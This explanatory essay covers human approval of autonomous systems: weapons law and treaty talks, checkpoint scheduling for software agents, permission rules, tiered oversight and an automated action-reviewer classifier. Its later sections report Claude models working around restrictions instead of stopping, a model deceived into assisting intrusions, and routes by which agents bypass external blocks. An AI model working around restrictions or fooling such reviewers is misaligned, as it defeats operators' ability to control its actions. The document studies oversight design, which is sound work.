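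The case for human command also depends on the machine understanding the commander's intent. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a commander and a machine cannot have mutual trust, and that researchers still lack good ways to define or measure a machine's understanding of a mission. A commander who relies on a human subordinate's initiative can usually base that trust on years of shared training.

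Outside the military, *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) reaches a similar view of drone swarms in disaster response. Longo thinks that people can have meaningful control without directing every drone movement. People and institutions should control the mission's purpose, its boundaries, the classifications that matter morally, and the rules for when the swarm must refer a decision to a person. They should also be able to intervene where feasible and review the results. The swarm could then search and map a flooded district by itself while people decide whom to rescue first.

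Longo's discussion of triage shows how much a mission approval can cover. One experimental drone system sorts injured people by signs such as heavy bleeding, consciousness and whether they can walk. Its designers added a violet category for cases where a drone cannot ethically declare someone dead. Anyone who approves a flight with this system also approves the sorting rules, which decide who gets help, even if she knows only the search area, the route and the time. Drones may also mismeasure the signs those rules depend on. In one experiment Longo cites, drone-based heart-rate readings failed in a third of recordings.

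### Approving a software plan

A software agent that works from a plan first inspects the files or machines it will change and lists the steps it intends to take. The user edits and approves the plan, and the agent then carries it out. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) points to Magentic-UI, an experimental interface for agents in which users can reject a plan, approve specific steps and pause the work.

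They argue that errors early in a task often come from a badly communicated goal. Reviewing a plan is an easy way to find such errors. If the administrator said "update the servers" and meant only those in the Frankfurt data centre, she will see the mistake in the plan's list of machines before an agent updates any of them.

A useful plan for updating 400 servers would list the machines in each batch of 20, put the two copies of any database in different batches, and specify when the agents should stop. A plan with only the instruction "install the update safely on all servers" leaves those decisions to the agents and gives the administrator little to judge.

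### Where to put the checkpoints

Even with a good plan, the administrator has to decide when to check the work. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a problem of saving time. They first watched eight people use three existing agents in 40 trials, on tasks such as booking travel and editing a picture. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

Most trials followed the same pattern. People checked the result against what they had wanted. If it was wrong, they diagnosed the problem by going through the steps from the beginning until they found the first error. They then corrected the agent, which redid the work from that step onwards. All 40 trials included a check, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 ended in a correction.

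The researchers turned this pattern into a formula. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next checkpoint comes after step j. The expected time for the rest of the task is the sum of three parts:

- the time to confirm the result at step j;
- the probability that all steps from i + 1 to j are right × the best expected time from step j to the end;
- for each step m that could contain the first error, the probability of that error × (the time to diagnose steps i + 1 to m + the time to correct step m + the time to redo steps m to j + the best expected time from step m − 1 to the end).

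If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the probability that the first error falls on the third step is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%. A program chooses the checkpoints by working backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check. For each possible starting point, it picks the next checkpoint that gives the lowest expected time.

A two-step example can be worked out by hand. An agent builds an installation package and then installs it on 20 test servers. Each step takes ten minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, and a faulty package ruins the installation. The administrator needs one minute to confirm a result and one minute to inspect each step when she looks for an error. We can leave out the 20 minutes of the first run and her time correcting the agent, because they are the same no matter when she checks.

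Suppose she has already confirmed the package. The installation then costs her one minute for the final check. There is also a 10% chance that she has to inspect the step, wait for the agent to redo it, and face the same expected time again. If E is that expected time:

E = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 10 + E), so E = 2.33 minutes

If she checks after both steps, the expected time for the whole task is:

A = 1 + 0.9 × 2.33 + 0.1 × (1 + 10 + A), so A = 4.67 minutes

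If she checks only at the end, a faulty package means redoing both steps, while a faulty installation means redoing one:

B = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 20 + B) + 0.09 × (2 + 10 + 2.33), so B = 4.88 minutes

The extra check saves a little time. But if each step succeeded 99% of the time, the check would increase the time she needs from 1.35 minutes to 2.24. Zhou and colleagues found the same tendency in a simulated 16-step image-editing task. The best schedule had a check after nearly every step when steps succeeded 70% of the time or less, and only the final check when they succeeded 99% of the time.

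They then tested the model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and the researchers planted an error in six of each person's seven trials. The average completion time was 265 seconds when people checked only at the end and 229 seconds with the model's checkpoints, a reduction of 13.54%. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks. Each confirmation also took 38% less time, since people had fewer steps to think about.

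Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. This suggests that the administrator should check the first batch of 20 servers closely and check less often after that.

The experiment is good evidence that a few checks can beat a single check at the end, at least for agents that often fail. It did not include a comparison in which people checked every step. The researchers set the agent's success rate at 87.5% to 93% per step, so even a ten-step task would usually contain an error. Intermediate checks would save less time with a more reliable agent.

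A bigger limitation is that the model counts only time. It assumes the agent can fix any mistake by redoing the work, which is true of a shopping basket but not of a deleted customer database or a missile strike. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. The model also assumes people recognise an error when they check, but participants in the first study missed an error in five of the 40 trials.

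Finally, the model covers one agent doing one step after another. If 20 sub-agents reach their checkpoints at different times, the administrator again faces a stream of requests. She can avoid this by placing the checks between batches, when all the sub-agents have finished and she can review the 20 servers together.

### When the plan goes stale

Defenders of action-level approval can still object that the facts may change after someone approves a plan. Ekelhof writes that military targets and their surroundings change continually, so staff have to keep updating the intelligence, and that failing to recheck it can lead to unlawful attacks.

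One remedy is to make the approval expire. Suppose each hour carries a 5% chance of a change that would have made the approver say no. The chance of such a change is then about 2.5% over half an hour, 26% over six hours and 37% over nine. This is why Roorda advises shortening the time between the decision and its effect. It also suggests that the administrator should approve the first three hours at ten o'clock and renew the approval at one, if she is willing to stay up.

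The approval can also lapse when a named condition changes. For the server job, the administrator might name these:

- Two servers in a batch have failed.
- A database no longer has a second copy running.
- Somebody has edited a settings file that the plan relies on.
- The manufacturer has withdrawn the update.

The system should check the conditions before each batch rather than leave this to the agents, which are poor at noticing when their permission has ended. The operator of the armed drones could likewise approve a strike on the formation for one hour, provided the tanks stay together in the valley and the drones detect no civilian vehicles nearby. If the tanks scattered before the drones arrived, the approval would end and the operator would have to decide again.

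Such conditions work only if the system can detect the change. A rule about civilian vehicles would not have helped the F-16 pilot, who could not see through the cloud. It is also hard to decide how large a change should end the approval. If every small change ends it, the administrator will be approving individual actions again by midnight, but if almost nothing does, she has in effect approved a policy. The 5% limit in the evacuation story is a reasonable compromise because it let the vehicle handle the dust alone but required it to report the detour.

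A similar question arises when an agent makes a mistake and replans, because the remaining steps may differ from those the user approved. If the new steps stay within the original limits on machines, time and risk, the old approval can reasonably cover them. If they include restarting a server that was not among the approved machines, the agent needs new approval.

The plan must also specify what happens when the approval lapses, because stopping can do damage too. An agent that stops halfway through an update may leave the payment service switched off. The administrator could tell the agents to restore the last working version on any unfinished server and start no new batch. A drone can usually fly home, but the vehicle carrying the wounded soldier may have no safe place to stop, so before it leaves, its commander has to decide what it may do if it loses contact.

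## The case for approving a standing policy

Supporters of policy-level approval want people to make most of their decisions by setting rules in advance, when they have time and advisers. The machines then act within those rules. For example, a commander can decide before a vehicle leaves what it may do if its radio fails, even though that may never happen.

The case for a standing policy is clearest when nobody could decide at the moment of action. A gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles has only a few seconds to fire. An underwater drone may patrol for weeks while nothing happens, and no operator can stay attentive that long. A policy also saves the administrator from writing a new plan for each security update that manufacturers release during the year. Approving a rule takes her the same time whether it covers 20 restarts or 20,000.

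### Rules of engagement

Armed forces already govern people this way. Rules of engagement are orders about when, where, against whom and with what soldiers may use force. A rule can permit something, forbid it or reserve the decision for a higher commander. Commanders and lawyers settle the rules before any encounter, and often make them stricter than the law of war requires.

Air defence units use very short standing policies. Under "weapons hold", a crew may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at aircraft it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", at any aircraft it has not identified as friendly. A crew that cannot identify an airliner may therefore fire at it under "weapons free" but not under "weapons tight". When commanders approve a policy, much of what they approve is how it treats doubtful cases like this.

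Soldiers also interpret their rules. A soldier whose orders allow fire at any car that ignores a checkpoint may hold fire after seeing that the driver is lost and frightened. A machine with the same rule would hold fire only if somebody had thought of lost drivers beforehand. S. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist who, like Hepworth and colleagues, writes about "meaningful human command", expects orders for machines to be longer for this reason. Devitt says they would have to set out many more options and decision paths than orders for people, which leave them room to get the job done.

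### Advance control directives

Devitt proposes an advance control directive for this purpose, modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. Doctors have worked with advance care directives since the 1970s. These directives show that a person can make a grave decision before the situation arises, and that the decision is still theirs.

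An advance control directive would govern a machine while people cannot intervene. It would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, the types of mission it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for each function. It would also require records for later review. Devitt's less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship.

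Most of the work would come before the commander approves the policy. The commander would watch the machine in simulation with legal advisers, engineers and experienced operators, at a speed people can follow. They would slow down the simulation of a cyber defence system that reacts in milliseconds so they could discuss each decision, and speed through the uneventful stretches of an undersea patrol. They would run a swarm through many risky situations and study the range of results. Devitt borrows the idea of informed consent to argue that a commander who received only part of the relevant information has not made a free decision and cannot be fully responsible for it.

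Devitt admits there is a lot of evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly near the end of life, and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what happens then. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be restricted to a few functions and will not change its mind about the agreement.

That reply addresses only part of the problem. Restricting the machine doesn't make the battlefield more predictable, and the medical directives failed largely because circumstances changed in ways that weren't foreseen. A drone out of radio contact also has nobody to notice that its instructions don't fit the situation, as a doctor or relative reading a directive at the bedside can. The proposal is strongest for settings like the collapsed mine, where few things can happen and most of them are known.

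### Allow, ask and deny

Software developers write their standing policies in permission languages, which are formats for rules that a program can check. A rule may refer to a tool (an operation the agent can request), to the arguments (the details the agent fills in) and to the resource (the machine, file or account it wants to affect). The administrator's policy might look like this:

| Effect | Tool | Arguments and conditions | Resource |
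|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | Delete | Any | Customer databases |
| Ask | Restart | Any | Payment servers |
| Allow | Restart | From 10 pm to 4 am, with a backup less than a day old | All other servers |
| Allow | Install | Update carries the manufacturer's signature | All servers |

Suppose the program checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and refuses any request that no rule matches. At one in the morning, a sub-agent asks to restart server 240, which has a six-hour-old backup. No deny or ask rule applies, and the third rule allows the restart, so it goes ahead. If the sub-agent asks to restart server 112, which handles payments, the program sends the request to the administrator. If it asks to restart server 240 at nine in the morning, no rule matches and the program refuses.

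The order in which the program checks the rules, and its default when no rule applies, matter as much as the rules themselves. If the program allowed any action that no rule mentioned, it would allow the nine o'clock restart, much as "weapons free" would allow firing on an unidentified airliner.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built a language of this kind, called Progent. It lets a developer allow or forbid a tool call based on the tool's name and the values of its arguments, and a program checks each call before it runs. Because the check is ordinary code, it still blocks a forbidden call when a malicious web page has persuaded the agent to attempt it. A language model can also draft the rules, which saves work, but a person has to read the draft and agree to it before it counts as an approved policy.

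Rules that specify only the tool are easy to write but usually too permissive. "May send email" allows a message to a colleague, but also one that sends the customer list to a stranger. Limiting the recipient's address would allow the first and block the second. However, a study with 113 participants found that people who write their own rules tend to allow too much.

In companies, this kind of delegation is still meant to be rare. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, describe five levels of permission for agents there in *Separating Capability from Permission*. At the third level, people supervise a workflow and either approve the agent's actions or make sure somebody can undo them. At the fourth, they set a goal and constraints but do not approve the steps, which is close to approving a mission. At the fifth, they authorize a policy and its boundaries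 before operation begins, and the agent makes the decisions.

Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay at the first three levels, even where the agent is capable of more. They informally call the fifth level "mind off", which means that all the thinking has to happen before the agent starts. When something goes wrong at that level, they look for the cause in the policy or the organisation's governance rather than in a single mistaken step.

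### Payment mandates

The difference between approving an action and approving a rule is especially clear with shopping agents. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 so that shops and payment companies could check what a user had authorized an agent to buy. The user signs a mandate, a digital permission that nobody can alter without invalidating the signature.

In the 2025 version, a user who was present signed a "cart mandate" for specific goods at a specific price. A user who would be absent instead signed an "intent mandate", which stated conditions such as a price limit and a deadline. The agent could later complete a purchase that met those conditions.

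Suppose a music fan signs a mandate for an agent to buy two tickets to Friday's concert before noon tomorrow, for at most $300 in total. The agent could buy two good seats for $280, but two seats in different parts of the hall, or two non-refundable seats behind a pillar, would also satisfy the mandate. She could rule out some of the purchases she would regret by requiring adjacent, refundable seats, and she could keep adding conditions until she would accept any purchase they allow. Her signature proves that she agreed to the conditions, but not that she considered the possibility of seats behind a pillar.

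A mandate to buy tickets for one concert also ends after one purchase, while a rule to reorder printer ink whenever it runs low stays in force. A mistake in that rule repeats until somebody notices.

### Judging every strike in advance

A commander who approves a standing rule for weapons needs a much stricter test than a music fan who can tolerate a seat behind a pillar. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an ICRC position paper from October 2025, updated that December, provides one.

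The test starts from the meaning of "attack", because the main duties in the law of war apply to attacks. Suppose a commander releases drones that may strike several vehicles over a day. The whole day could count as one attack, or each strike could be a separate one. An attack could begin when she releases the drones, or later, when a drone's sensors find a vehicle. The ICRC holds that each time a weapon selects and engages a particular person or object is a separate attack, and that each attack begins when a person activates the weapon.

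Counting each strike separately prevents the abuse that Article 36 feared, where one broad approval covers strikes that would be illegal on their own. Dating the attack from activation gives the duty to judge it to somebody who can still carry it out. If the attack began only when the sensors found a vehicle, that duty would arise when no person was left to fulfill it. The ICRC cites the rules on landmines as a precedent, since several of them apply from the time somebody lays the mine.

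The commander must therefore judge all the possible strikes when she activates the weapon. This covers whatever might trigger a strike, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active, and it includes any relevant change that she could reasonably foresee. The requirement can be put as a condition on the policy:

*Let S be the set of all foreseeable strikes that the policy permits. A person may approve the policy only if every strike in S would be lawful.*

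A good average does not satisfy this condition. If a rule would produce 99 excellent strikes and one on a school bus, and the commander could have foreseen the strike on the bus, she may not approve the rule, even if human pilots might have hit two buses.

The ICRC's one allowance is that when several strikes serve a single purpose, the commander may consider that purpose when weighing the military advantage of each. For example, drones might hunt individual radars as part of an operation against an enemy's whole air defence system. The operation must still be a finite event with defined limits, so a standing patrol would not qualify.

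The ICRC's reading divides force into smaller units than Article 36 does, since Article 36 accepts that one attack can include strikes on several objects. But it is more permissive in another way, because it does not require a new human decision before each strike. One activation can lawfully begin many attacks if the commander was in a position to judge them all, so standing policies remain possible in principle.

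But approval beforehand is not enough, because the duty to call off an unlawful attack continues after the weapon is activated. The ICRC points out that instructions issued in advance cannot meet this duty by themselves, so it wants an operator who can watch the weapon and switch it off or, where this is not feasible, a weapon that destroys or disables itself.

The paper acknowledges that states disagree about what an attack is and when it begins. A government that prefers to count a whole operation as one attack can find support for that view, so the condition is a respected institution's interpretation, not settled law.

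### How limits shrink the set

No commander could examine every strike that a loosely worded rule permits. The ICRC proposes limiting the weapon until the set of permitted strikes is small enough to judge. Adding a limit to a policy can only remove strikes from that set, so a tighter policy is never harder to justify than the looser one it replaces.

Suppose a patrol area contains 100 one-kilometre squares, the drones may strike five types of vehicle, and the rule runs for a week, or 168 hours. The rule then allows strikes in 100 × 5 × 168, or 84,000, combinations of place, type and hour. A rule limited to one type of tank, four squares and one hour allows only four combinations, and the commander can look at pictures of all four squares.

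The count treats all combinations alike, and some limits matter more because they remove particular dangers:

| Limit | Strikes it removes |
|---|---|
| Only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships | A truck that carried soldiers yesterday and carries refugees today |
| A short period | Strikes after the situation has changed |
| A small area | Strikes in places that nobody has examined |
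| Only places without civilians | A lawful target with a family sheltering beside it |
| A maximum number of engagements | Further strikes after the first has gone wrong |

The limit on targets is needed because a weapon recognises a general profile, such as a shape or a heat pattern. If an army requisitions a bus in the morning and returns it in the afternoon, the bus's military status changes but its profile doesn't. A tank usually stays a military object until it is destroyed. The ICRC would therefore confine autonomous weapons to objects like tanks and prohibit their use against people, who can surrender or be wounded seconds before a strike.

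The earlier rule, which lets patrolling drones strike any armoured vehicle inside an area, fails badly. It sets no time limit or maximum number of strikes, and it doesn't require the drones to stay away from civilians. The term "armoured vehicle" also includes armoured ambulances, which the law protects.

A version that might meet the ICRC's condition would allow the drones to strike at most five tanks of a named model, in a valley that scouts have found empty of civilians, during the next hour, with an operator watching who can recall them. These limits make the policy very similar to a mission. On land, a policy usually meets the condition once its author has narrowed it to a limited task in a known place. The main exceptions are defences such as a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles, where the target is military by nature and civilians are usually absent. The ICRC reports that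 armed forces already use most autonomous weapons other than mines under roughly those conditions.

The same exercise helps the administrator. Her rule to install any security update from the manufacturer, on any server with a recent backup, would permit installing a faulty update on every server at noon on the busiest shopping day of the year. The rule would no longer permit this if she limited the hours and allowed only 20 servers a day until the update had run for two days without trouble.

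### Fifty engagements or five

Even a well-drafted rule will sometimes produce a strike that it should not have allowed, because sensors and software make mistakes. Suppose the chance of an error is 1% in each engagement, and that the errors are independent, meaning that one makes another no more likely. The chance that an engagement goes right is 0.99. The chance that n engagements all go right is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times, so:

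chance of at least one error = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance of at least one error is 4.9% over five engagements and 39.5% over 50. Engineers would have to cut the error rate from one in a hundred to about one in a thousand to bring the chance over 50 engagements down to 4.9%. If a standing policy sets no maximum number of engagements, the chance of an error approaches certainty the longer the policy runs.

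This affects what a commander can claim not to have foreseen. Nobody can promise that a weapon will never fail, and the ICRC asks only for a reasonable degree of certainty about its effects. An error with a 4.9% chance of happening might pass as an accident, but the commander should expect one with a 39.5% chance.

A maximum of five engagements does not help, however, if the commander renews it without looking at the results. Ten missions of five engagements together carry the same 39.5% risk as one mission of 50. The maximum is useful because it creates a pause in which somebody can review the results and decide whether to continue. The formula also understates the danger when errors share a cause, as they can in a swarm.

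The same arithmetic is less worrying for the administrator. With a 1% failure rate, 400 restarts have a 98.2% chance of at least one failure, and she should expect about four. She can usually repair a failed restart, so she cares about the number of failures and can tell the agents to stop after two failures in a batch. That limit would not work as well for strikes, because the first wrong strike may already have killed someone.

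### The Geneva draft

States have discussed similar limits for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of weapon. *Rolling text* (2025), the December 18 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), says that states should make sure the people responsible for a weapon can anticipate and control its effects. Ways to do this include limiting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that the weapon can undertake by itself.

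Another clause requires that the weapon be unable to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, even by learning during use. Otherwise a commander could approve a standing policy in the morning and have a different one in force by the afternoon.

The group had provisionally agreed on these formulations, but none would be final until the whole text was agreed. Agreement was probably easier because the text says that states "should" ensure these things, which is weaker than "shall". The December version also restricted the weapons to military objects, but that restriction was gone by July 2026. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to confine the weapons to military objectives by nature and to prohibit weapons that target people.

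The draft still contained the other limits on September 1. Human Rights Watch, in a statement delivered that day, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), listed limits on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements, and urged states to adopt that text or a stronger one. The chair later told a UN preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on September 4. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls that report heavily watered down.

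The convention's review conference then met from November 16 to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty. The main positions were:

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Sought a binding protocol | Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, at the head of a larger group |
| Took a position in between | France, which proposed a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany, which backed an "international instrument" |
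| Resisted binding rules | Russia and the United States and, according to two European Union diplomats, Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey |

Supporters of a treaty argued that governments wrote the existing laws of war without automated targeting in mind. According to Jurist, Russia argued that those laws already cover the technology, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

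Campaigners from Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) gives their worldwide count as 130 supporters, which must include states outside the convention because it has fewer than 130 members. The number of supporters had little effect because the convention works by consensus and one state can block a decision.

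Løvold describes how the text weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning on November 21, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" because Russia objected, and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and left open whether it will be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward, but the ICRC regretted it.

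No treaty specific to autonomous weapons yet requires a government's policy for them to limit duration or the number of engagements. Each government applies its own interpretation of the general law, and some will interpret it less strictly than the ICRC does.

### Rules that the machine can ignore

Even with a binding treaty, a machine may not follow the rules it is given. A language model told never to submit forms on outside websites may submit one anyway, because the instruction is one of several influences on its behavior, and a strong push to finish the task can outweigh it.

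*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, an October 2026 report from Anthropic, describes Claude models taking actions on real websites that nobody intended, during tests and in the company's own work. In most cases, the model met a restriction that someone at the company had set and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal, but this behavior is a serious objection to any approval that consists only of instructions.

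The usual reply is to enforce the policy outside the model. The agent sends its request to a separate program, which holds the passwords and checks the rules. If the rules forbid a restart, the program does not carry it out, however good the agent's reasons sound. Progent works this way. Anthropic also responded with a control outside the model. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, so the models being tested could not submit forms.

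External enforcement has to cover every route to the forbidden result. If the program blocks the restart tool but the agent can type commands on the server, the agent can still restart the machine with a command. The agent must not be able to edit the rules either.

A harder problem is that a simple program can enforce only what it can measure, such as whether a time, address, amount or count is within a limit. It can't check whether a server is "not serving customers" unless somebody defines that in terms of traffic, and it certainly can't check whether a strike would be lawful. The administrator could give such questions to another language model, which is more flexible but can be wrong or misled in much the same way as the agent.

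Simple equipment can enforce the Geneva draft's limits on duration, area and number of engagements. A timer can disarm a drone after an hour, a navigation unit can disarm it at the edge of the valley, and loading it with two missiles limits it to two shots. The limit on target type depends on the weapon recognising a tank, and this is where it makes errors. A commander can therefore rely on that limit far less than on the other three, and should set the area and time so tightly that there would be nothing civilian to hit if the weapon misidentified a target.

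## The case for asking a person only about high-consequence actions

Under the administrator's policy, the agents could restart most servers by themselves but had to ask before restarting a payment server. Several companies that build agents now recommend extending this idea to everything agents do, so that routine actions proceed without asking and a person decides only on the few that are irreversible, costly or sensitive.

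The argument starts from the fact that some actions do far more harm than others. A sub-agent that copies a file into the wrong folder wastes a minute of someone's time, while one that deletes the customer database and its backups could close the company. The administrator gives both the same 20 seconds if she approves every action, and considers neither when the agents act if she has approved a standing policy without exceptions.

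### Which actions deserve a question

Supporters mostly use four criteria to decide when an agent should ask. The most common is reversibility. The administrator can restore a settings file from a backup, but she can't take back an email sent to 10,000 customers. The second is who is affected. Breaking a test machine inconveniences her, while stopping the payment service harms shoppers who know nothing about the update. The third is the size of the effect, since the same command can restart one server or all 400. The fourth is uncertainty. If an agent can't tell whether server 240 is in use, a question may be worthwhile even though most restarts are harmless.

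A rough calculation shows how the criteria combine. Asking pays off when:

chance the action is wrong × cost if it is wrong × chance the person catches it > cost of asking

Suppose each question costs the company $5 in delay and the administrator's time. An ordinary restart goes wrong 1% of the time and costs $100 to repair. Even if the administrator caught every mistake, asking would save only $1 per restart, so the agent should go ahead without asking. A command to delete an old database might name the wrong database once in 1,000 times, but the loss would be $2 million. If the administrator catches just one such mistake in ten, each question still saves $200 on average.

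The calculation is less useful when somebody else bears the loss. A company will probably count an hour without payments as lost sales and forget the customer who couldn't order medicine. The calculation is also no use for deciding whether a strike is lawful. But it explains why supporters object to unnecessary questions. If people pay less attention as they get more requests, each pointless question makes them less likely to catch the next serious mistake.

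### Proceed, notify or ask

The usual scheme has three tiers. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions proceed. Medium-risk actions also proceed, but the system notifies the operator. High-risk or irreversible actions wait until a person approves them.

For the server update, the administrator might sort the actions like this:

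| Tier | Actions |
|---|---|
| Proceed | Read a log, copy the update to a server, check that the website loads |
| Notify | Restart an ordinary server that has a recent backup |
| Ask | Restart a payment server or the last running copy of a database, delete a backup, change more than 20 servers at once |

The middle tier, "notify", is the weakest because a notice helps only if the administrator reads it while she can still undo the action. If she goes to bed at midnight, a notice sent overnight gives no more protection than "proceed" until she reads it in the morning. An action that she could not undo should therefore never be in this tier.

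AWS also specifies that a request should contain the action, the agent's reasons, the likely impact and the history of the task. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. A program checks the tiers before the agent can act, and an automated filter removes clear violations so that people mainly see doubtful cases.

Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to computers that many scientists share. The agents in their system, PegasusAI Studio, always ask before submitting a large computing job, even when the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. A bad job can occupy machines that other people need, while a bad edit affects only one scientist's project.

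### Defined points, and one overseer for the chain

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, supports this approach in its companion report on agents. Because people cannot approve every action in a long chain, the report recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Between those points, people can watch the agents live, review finished actions in batches, or use AI to help with the checking. The report cites Singapore's governance framework, which lists four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits that the user has set.

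The report also recommends that developers use records of an agent's performance to decide when to relax an approval requirement. This makes sense for restarts, which happen hundreds of times a night, but is much harder to justify for rare disasters. If an agent makes a disastrous mistake in 1% of deletions, the chance of seeing none in 300 deletions is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A company therefore needs around 300 deletions without such a mistake before it can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%, and even 1% would be far too high for customer databases.

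When agents pass work to sub-agents or to another company's agents, the report advises whoever operates the orchestration layer to keep oversight coherent across the whole chain. Suppose the company running the orchestrator requires its own agents to ask before restarting a database, but a supplier's agent treats every restart as routine. If the orchestrator hands the database to the supplier's agent, that agent could restart it without asking, although nobody had decided to drop the requirement. Under the report's advice, the company has to prevent this, for instance by applying its own tiers to the supplier's agent too.

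### An authority check outside the model

Burak Oktenli, who studies the governance of autonomous systems, makes a military version of the argument in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute. American policy requires human judgement over the use of force, but Oktenli points out that nothing in a weapon's design guarantees it. If a machine acts by default and finishes before its supervisor can react, the commander is responsible for a decision she did not make.

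Oktenli rejects slowing the machines to human speed, which would give the advantage to an enemy who did not. He proposes three design requirements:

1. A mechanism outside the AI system decides whether it has permission to act. In a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, people linked to a state persuaded a model that it was taking part in an authorized defensive exercise, and it did most of the work of breaking into about thirty organizations. A safeguard inside the model can fall for the same story.
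2. Before a high-stakes action, the system waits for a set time. If authorization has not arrived by then, it aborts.
3. The system's freedom depends on what the action could affect. It may move or collect more sensor data by itself, but a person must authorize a strike near protected civilian buildings. It also turns to a person when it has reason to distrust its sensors.

The second requirement would have changed the outcome of Trabucco's imagined strike, where the drone fired while its operator was still deliberating. Under Oktenli's rule, the drone would have let the vehicle go. But doing nothing can be wrong when a missile is approaching a ship's gun or a payment server is half-updated. The AWS phrase "safe defaults" is better here than "inaction", because the designer then has to work out what is safe.

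The third requirement depends on information that the outside mechanism may not have. A map can show that a hospital stands 200 metres from the target, but not that a bus has just stopped there. Oktenli calls for a requirement that others can build and test, but offers no finished design.

### How an automated reviewer works

Fixed tiers work poorly for actions whose risk depends on context. Nobody can list beforehand every variation of a command that an agent might type. Several companies now use a second AI model, an automated reviewer, to judge each case.

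Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a reviewer of this kind in its "auto mode". The reviewer is a classifier, by default another Claude model, that sorts proposed actions into those to allow and those to block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions on most plans would start in this mode, after tests in which the reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than people did.

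As Anthropic describes the current version, an action goes through these steps:

1. The program checks the user's own deny, ask and allow rules, which are like those in the administrator's policy. Auto mode sets aside very broad permissions, such as one that allows any command.
2. If no rule matches, reading a file or editing one in the project folder generally proceeds.
3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier.
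4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the job.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the results of those calls, so text on a malicious web page cannot reach it directly. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the designers also removed the agent's own explanations so that they couldn't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. People reviewing an AWS request read the agent's reasons, so they don't have this protection.

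Removing this material leaves the classifier with less evidence. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job 123, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up that number or guessed it. In the original design, a quick first check favored blocking, and the model reasoned at length only about the actions that check had flagged.

The actions blocked by default include running code straight from the internet, releasing software to a live system, deleting cloud storage in bulk, switching off automatic tests, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. Starting another agent that runs without approvals or a restricted environment is also blocked. Installing software that the project already lists is allowed.

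Anthropic divides the classifier's rules into hard denials, which no request can override, and soft denials, which a listed exception or an explicit request can override. For example, "force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, a command that overwrites a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not. Such permission normally covers only one action.

The administrator can also set limits in conversation. If she writes "don't restart anything until I've checked the backups", the classifier blocks restarts until she lifts the limit, regardless of the agent's own assessment of the backups. But the classifier finds this limit by rereading the conversation, so the limit no longer applies if the program shortens a long conversation and drops her message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit she needs to guarantee.

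### When the person gets the decision back

When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually tries another route without stopping to ask the user. The user gets a notification and may approve the action later. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action.

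This arrangement works poorly when the administrator is asleep. In an unattended run with no way to show a prompt, the agent keeps working on the rest of the task after reaching the limit, and the blocked action stays blocked. Claude Code also denies an action if the classifier returns no usable answer, which fits Oktenli's rule that missing authorization should mean no action.

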